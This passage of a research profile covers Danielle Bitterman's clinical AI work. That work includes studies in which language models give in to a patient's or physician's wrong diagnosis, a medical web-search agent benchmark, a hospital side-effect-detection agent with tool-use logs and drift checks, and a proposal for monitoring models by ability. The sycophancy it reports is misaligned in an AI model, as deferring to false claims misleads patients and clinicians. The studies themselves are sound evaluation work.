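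In its own experiment, Bitterman's group tested nine models on 1,391 cases. A simulated patient described the symptoms, received a diagnosis, then insisted three times on a different, wrong one without adding any medical information. On average, the models agreed with the wrong diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. The two that did best, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, were the free versions of the most widely used chat assistants at the time. When the wrong diagnosis was close to the correct one, Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the patient's disease was invented, the rates were 0% and 2.8%, compared with 50% for Gemma-3-27B, an older open model.

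Those figures leave out changes to a diagnosis that the patient had not suggested. When the patient suggested a closely related disease, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations, usually to something else. Across the nine models, the diagnosis changed more often for a patient who only expressed doubt than for most of those who named a disease, which suggests that the models treat disagreement itself as evidence.

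Other tests also found large differences between models. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed 19 models for care that went against guidelines. Some models gave in every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini refused in all 75 of their encounters, even when instructed to be empathetic. Neither size nor release date consistently predicted which models would refuse.

The drug-name study could not detect whether models changed their answers during a conversation, because each request was a single message. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) criticizes earlier medical sycophancy tests in general for this limitation. In 1.2 million trials with five open models, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) found in *Why LLMs Give In* that the models went along with a false claim in 2.5% of cases when it came with the first question, and in 7.0% when the user raised it after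 a correct answer. The models gave in more readily to users who claimed to be physicians, which is a problem for tools that hospitals buy for physicians.

In *Stop Listening to Me!*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 difficult published cases and suggested wrong diagnoses one after another. Its accuracy was only 2.3 percentage points lower than when it saw all the options at once. But its score fell by 29.5 points when every option was wrong and the right answer was "none of the above".

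None of these experiments repeats the request for a misleading letter, so the 100% rate from the drug-name study has been shown only for models from 2023 and 2024. Most of the later rates are far lower, partly because resisting a patient's opinion is a different task from refusing to write something. Ping and colleagues also found that the rate depended more on the medical question than on the model. A hospital would therefore learn more from testing a model on the questions its own patients ask than from any published rate.

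## What has Bitterman worked on and argued for since 2025?

Since 2025, Bitterman has worked increasingly on AI agents and on how hospitals can keep checking AI after they start using it. Her group tested whether agents could find medical facts on the web, helped deploy an agent in a hospital system, and proposed a new way to monitor language models. In her public writing, she has argued that clinicians should help design and test medical AI as well as use it.

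### Aims and grants

The Bitterman Lab works in four areas, according to an unofficial copy of its website: evaluating and overseeing models, extracting information from cancer patients' records, educating patients and supporting doctors' decisions, and testing AI in clinics. The lab announced three grants on the site in 2025.

In January, the American Cancer Society and ASTRO funded a project that uses NLP to study the long-term side effects of radiotherapy. The group had earlier studied esophagitis, which usually appears during treatment or soon after, but other harms can take years to emerge. In March, the National Cancer Institute awarded a five-year grant for research on AI and the side effects of immunotherapy. The group's papers acknowledge both grants but do not describe the projects, so the topics given here come from the laboratory's own account.

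In July, the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American research funder, awarded a grant to a project on informed consent that Bitterman leads with Dmitriy Dligach of Loyola University Chicago. Before joining a clinical trial, patients have to sign a document explaining its purpose, risks and possible benefits, which is often long and technical. The project will receive $1,052,296 over four years, according to Loyola University's *Loyola’s Dr. Dligach Co-Leads $1M AI Project to Simplify Clinical Trial Consent*.

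The team plans to turn consent documents into plain-language summaries and build a chatbot that answers patients' questions. Cancer patients and trial staff will help design both. For safety, the team intends to use "Constitutional AI", a method in which a model checks and revises its answers against a written list of principles. Sycophancy would be a particular hazard because a patient who badly wants a trial drug to work may ask leading questions.

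### Finding medical facts on the web

*MedBrowseComp* (Chen, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI systems could find facts scattered across several medical websites. Shan Chen and Pedro Moreira led the work, while Bitterman oversaw it and secured the funding. The team linked each of 121 cancer trials on HemOnc.org to its published paper, its entry in the official trial registry, American drug approval records and stock market data. They then used this material to write 605 questions at five levels of difficulty, based on how many steps it takes to find the answer. Every answer is short and easy to check, such as a date or a name.

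One of the hardest questions concerns a trial with the registry number NCT00974311. To answer it, an agent has to:

1. look up the trial and find which treatment worked better
2. pick out the ingredient of that treatment that begins with E
3. find the company that most recently won American approval for the ingredient, up to December 2024
4. check whether the company is on a US stock market, and find its ticker symbol
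5. find the opening share price on the day of the approval.

In a chain like this, an agent that got each step right 80% of the time would answer only about a third of five-step questions correctly (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Some of the systems were too expensive or awkward to run on all 605 questions, so the team also made a set of 50, with ten at each level. Three of the systems in the table were "deep research" tools, which search repeatedly before answering. The fourth, Claude, operated a web browser by looking at screenshots and clicking. Partly correct answers earned half a point.

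| Steps needed | OpenAI o3, deep research | Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | Perplexity, deep research | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total of 50 | 25.5 | 24.5 | 20 | 18 |

Repeated searching helped. With ordinary search, o3 scored 19 and Gemini 14. The agents often failed because they chose a poor source, such as a press release when the official drug register had the answer. In a separate test of simpler lookups, Claude found the right PubMed number (the identifier of a medical paper) for only 11.6% of trials, but for 43.0% when the team started it on HemOnc.org's home page. A hospital might therefore get better results by pointing an agent to a trusted source than by letting it search freely.

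The scores on the full set need careful interpretation because the correct answer to about a quarter of the questions was "not applicable". The best system on that set, Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search, got 30.1% right overall and 24.5% when those questions were excluded. Perplexity's Sonar Pro answered 70 of the 121 four-step questions correctly, and the answer to all 70 was "not applicable".

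Chen and colleagues write that each question mirrors a clinically meaningful search. That is hard to accept for the question about a share price, although it is still a fair test of whether an agent can follow a long trail of information. The team did not show the agents' answers to practising clinicians or test clinicians on the same questions.

All these scores date from April and May 2025. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the scores are now mainly useful as a baseline. By August 2025, *MedResearcher-R1* (2025) had used the 50-question set to test its agent for medical research.

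### An agent that looks for immunotherapy side effects

Immune checkpoint inhibitors are drugs that help the immune system attack cancer, but they can also cause it to attack healthy organs. These side effects can appear weeks or months after treatment and affect almost any part of the body. Evidence of them is often buried in clinic notes. *A Field Guide to Deploying AI Agents in Clinical Practice* (Gallifant, Kellogg and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that looks for these side effects at Mass General Brigham. Jack Gallifant wrote the first draft and planned the study with Bitterman and Katherine Kellogg, a management professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

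At five each morning, the system collects new notes on patients who have had one of these drugs in the past year. An OpenAI model, running over a secure connection, searches the notes for side effects, proposes a severity grade and cites the supporting evidence. The run takes less than 30 minutes, and people then review the results. The system was first used to find patients for a biobank, a store of research samples, which had to register them within 96 hours of a side effect.

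The team set minimum scores in advance, then ran the agent on new notes for 12 weeks.

| Measure | Minimum | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Macro-F1 for detecting any side effect | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Median time to alert | under 2 days | 24 hours |
| Labels the human reviewer disagreed with | under 10% | 2% |

The last figure may overstate the agent's performance. Bitterman's group had found signs of automation bias in doctors who edited AI drafts, and someone checking the agent's labels could be swayed in the same way. The trial run also measured only detection, so it could not show whether patients fared better. During a three-month silent phase, the team checked the alerts but did not pass them on to other clinicians.

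Most of the paper is about everything other than the model. Gallifant and Kellogg interviewed 21 people who had worked on the project or on the hospital system's wider AI infrastructure. The team concluded that writing prompts and developing the model had taken less than 20% of the effort, and getting the system to work in the hospital more than 80%. They report no time records, so this is best read as a rough estimate. They sort the remaining work into five "heavy lifts":

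- **Data.** The team first planned to read notes in real time, which would have needed expensive custom engineering. Because the biobank could wait up to 96 hours, they settled for a research database that updated every 24 to 36 hours.
- **Validation.** Labelling a reliable set of test notes took about six months. The model sometimes blamed immunotherapy for a symptom when the note mentioned no immunotherapy at all, so people had to check its reasoning as well as its scores.
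- **Economic value.** Running the agent cost about $2 per 100 notes, but the team put the yearly cost of even a basic hospital set-up for such tools, including staff, at $0.6–1 million. Saving a tenth of a clinician's time on a task also doesn't cut costs by a tenth.
- **Drift.** A model's behaviour can change when its supplier updates it or when doctors start writing notes differently. The team proposed rescoring the agent every week on the same labelled notes and raising an alarm if its F1 fell by 5% or more. They had not yet evaluated these checks.
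- **Governance.** Someone has to be responsible for each decision, from data access to shutting the system down. The team found that monthly or ad hoc meetings suited the pace of new models better than the usual quarterly ones.

The lessons come from a single hospital system with an unusually large AI staff, and everyone interviewed had helped build or run what they described. A small hospital might not be able to do some of these tasks at all. Another team at Mass General tested a similar agent that looks for immunotherapy's side effects on the skin, in *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework for Identification of Cutaneous Immune-Related Adverse Events* (2026).

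The three lead researchers stressed different points in Walsh's *5 'heavy lifts' of deploying AI agents*, an article for MIT's business school. Bitterman said that agents could take on harder tasks but that the risk rises when "you're moving humans a little further out of the loop". Her team had therefore set rules for the agent's actions in advance and kept logs to check that it used only permitted tools and databases. Gallifant considered data pipelines the most underappreciated part of the work. Kellogg claimed that the agent was as accurate as research coordinators reading charts, and more consistent, but the field guide gives no direct comparison to support this.

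### Monitoring by ability

Weekly checks are manageable for one agent, but a hospital may use the same language model for hundreds of tasks. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose monitoring the abilities that those tasks share. Bitterman is the senior author, and Savova is a co-author.

Their argument starts with older medical AI, such as a model a hospital might train on its own patients' records to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model gets worse as the patients change, so it makes sense to track its performance on that task. Developers do not train a general language model for any one hospital task or group of patients, so it has no comparable starting point from which it must decline. Its performance varies instead with things such as the wording of a prompt, the length of a document or new medical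 knowledge, so the same weakness can turn up in many tasks at once.

Kellogg and colleagues sort tasks into families by ability, such as summarising, extracting information, translating and answering clinical questions. For each family, a hospital would track measures such as factual accuracy, fairness between patient groups and, where relevant, sycophancy. Software, including other language models used as judges, would do most of the screening, and people would review the cases it flagged.

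In their main example, which is hypothetical, a hospital uses one model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from recorded visits and write discharge instructions. Staff occasionally report missing information in all three, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. Once the hospital pools the reports, it finds that the model drops information when the input exceeds a certain length, and it fixes all three tools by shortening the input.

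An invented example shows why pooling can work. Suppose three tools each normally get two reports a week, and one week each gets four. If reports arrive independently, a particular tool would get four or more by chance about one week in seven, so nobody would worry. But the three tools together would get 12 or more by chance only about one week in 50.

Pooling can also hide a problem that affects only one use. If one tool's reports tripled to six while the other two tools stayed at two each, a total that high would occur by chance one time in 12, whereas a count that high for the one tool would occur about one time in 60. This seems the most serious objection to the proposal, and Kellogg and colleagues partly anticipate it. They accept that one fix may not suit every task and that the fault may lie in the software around the model. They recommend keeping sample inputs from every task, to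 test whether a failure is shared, and continuing to separately monitor the riskiest uses, such as treatment recommendations that no human checks.

Those samples help once someone has noticed a problem, but they don't ensure that anyone will notice a failure in a small, moderately risky task. A hospital that logs reports by task could look at both the separate and pooled counts with little extra effort. The proposal still needs a real-world test, since the paper contains no data from a hospital that has tried it. The judge models would need checking too, as Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge.

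### Bitterman's public arguments

In the 2025 magazine essay, Bitterman speaks only for herself and argues that enthusiasm for language models has hidden how hard it is to make them useful in clinics. She proposes three remedies.

The first is better benchmarks. Developers compete for high scores on tests that mostly reuse medical exam questions, and clinicians rarely help build those tests or even know they exist. Bitterman wants clinicians to choose the tasks, create the test data and set the score a model needs before clinical testing. Computer scientists would make sure the tests are secure and hard enough to expose weaknesses.

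Her second proposal is to test in stages, with more scrutiny for riskier uses. Testing would start with realistic simulations and low-risk uses in which an expert can catch and correct mistakes. She concedes that needless delay is also harmful, but argues that early harms could make patients and doctors distrust AI, which would slow it down more in the end. The immunotherapy agent followed a similar path, from tests on old notes to a silent trial and then limited use. The weak point is automation bias, the expert's tendency to trust the AI too readily. Bitterman raises this problem and calls for research on how to help clinicians oversee AI, but offers no solution.

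Finally, she wants clinicians and computer scientists to work together more closely. She writes that she is often one of a handful of clinicians at AI conferences, and that the two professions publish in different places and may never see each other's papers. She suggests joint conferences and journals, shared funding, and promotion rules that reward collaboration. She also calls clinicians' understanding of medical context a "nonautomatable asset". She offers little evidence in the essay that AI won't acquire this understanding, but her other proposals don't depend on that prediction. Even if a model understood clinical context perfectly, a hospital would still need independent tests to confirm it.

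*Preventing unrestricted and unmonitored AI experimentation in healthcare* (2025), an article listed on Bitterman's dblp page and written with Donnella Comeau and Celi, proposes transparency and accountability as the remedy for hospitals' use of AI without adequate checks. In January 2026, she discussed the pros and cons of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, on the Boston television station WCVB, according to the laboratory's news item, which gives no further details of her views.

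### Work in 2026

In 2026, the group published its study of how often models defer to a patient's wrong diagnosis. Bitterman is also the last author of *Proof of Time*, a January 2026 preprint listed on dblp, with Bingyang Ye as first author. It presents a benchmark for how well models judge scientific ideas, a subject well outside cancer care.

The group has announced nothing about its future since Bitterman's AstraZeneca post became public. The copy of its website, whose latest news is from January 2026, still names her as principal investigator and does not mention the company. At least one central member, Gallifant, has left and, according to Walsh, is now an engineer at Phare Health, building AI agents for health care.
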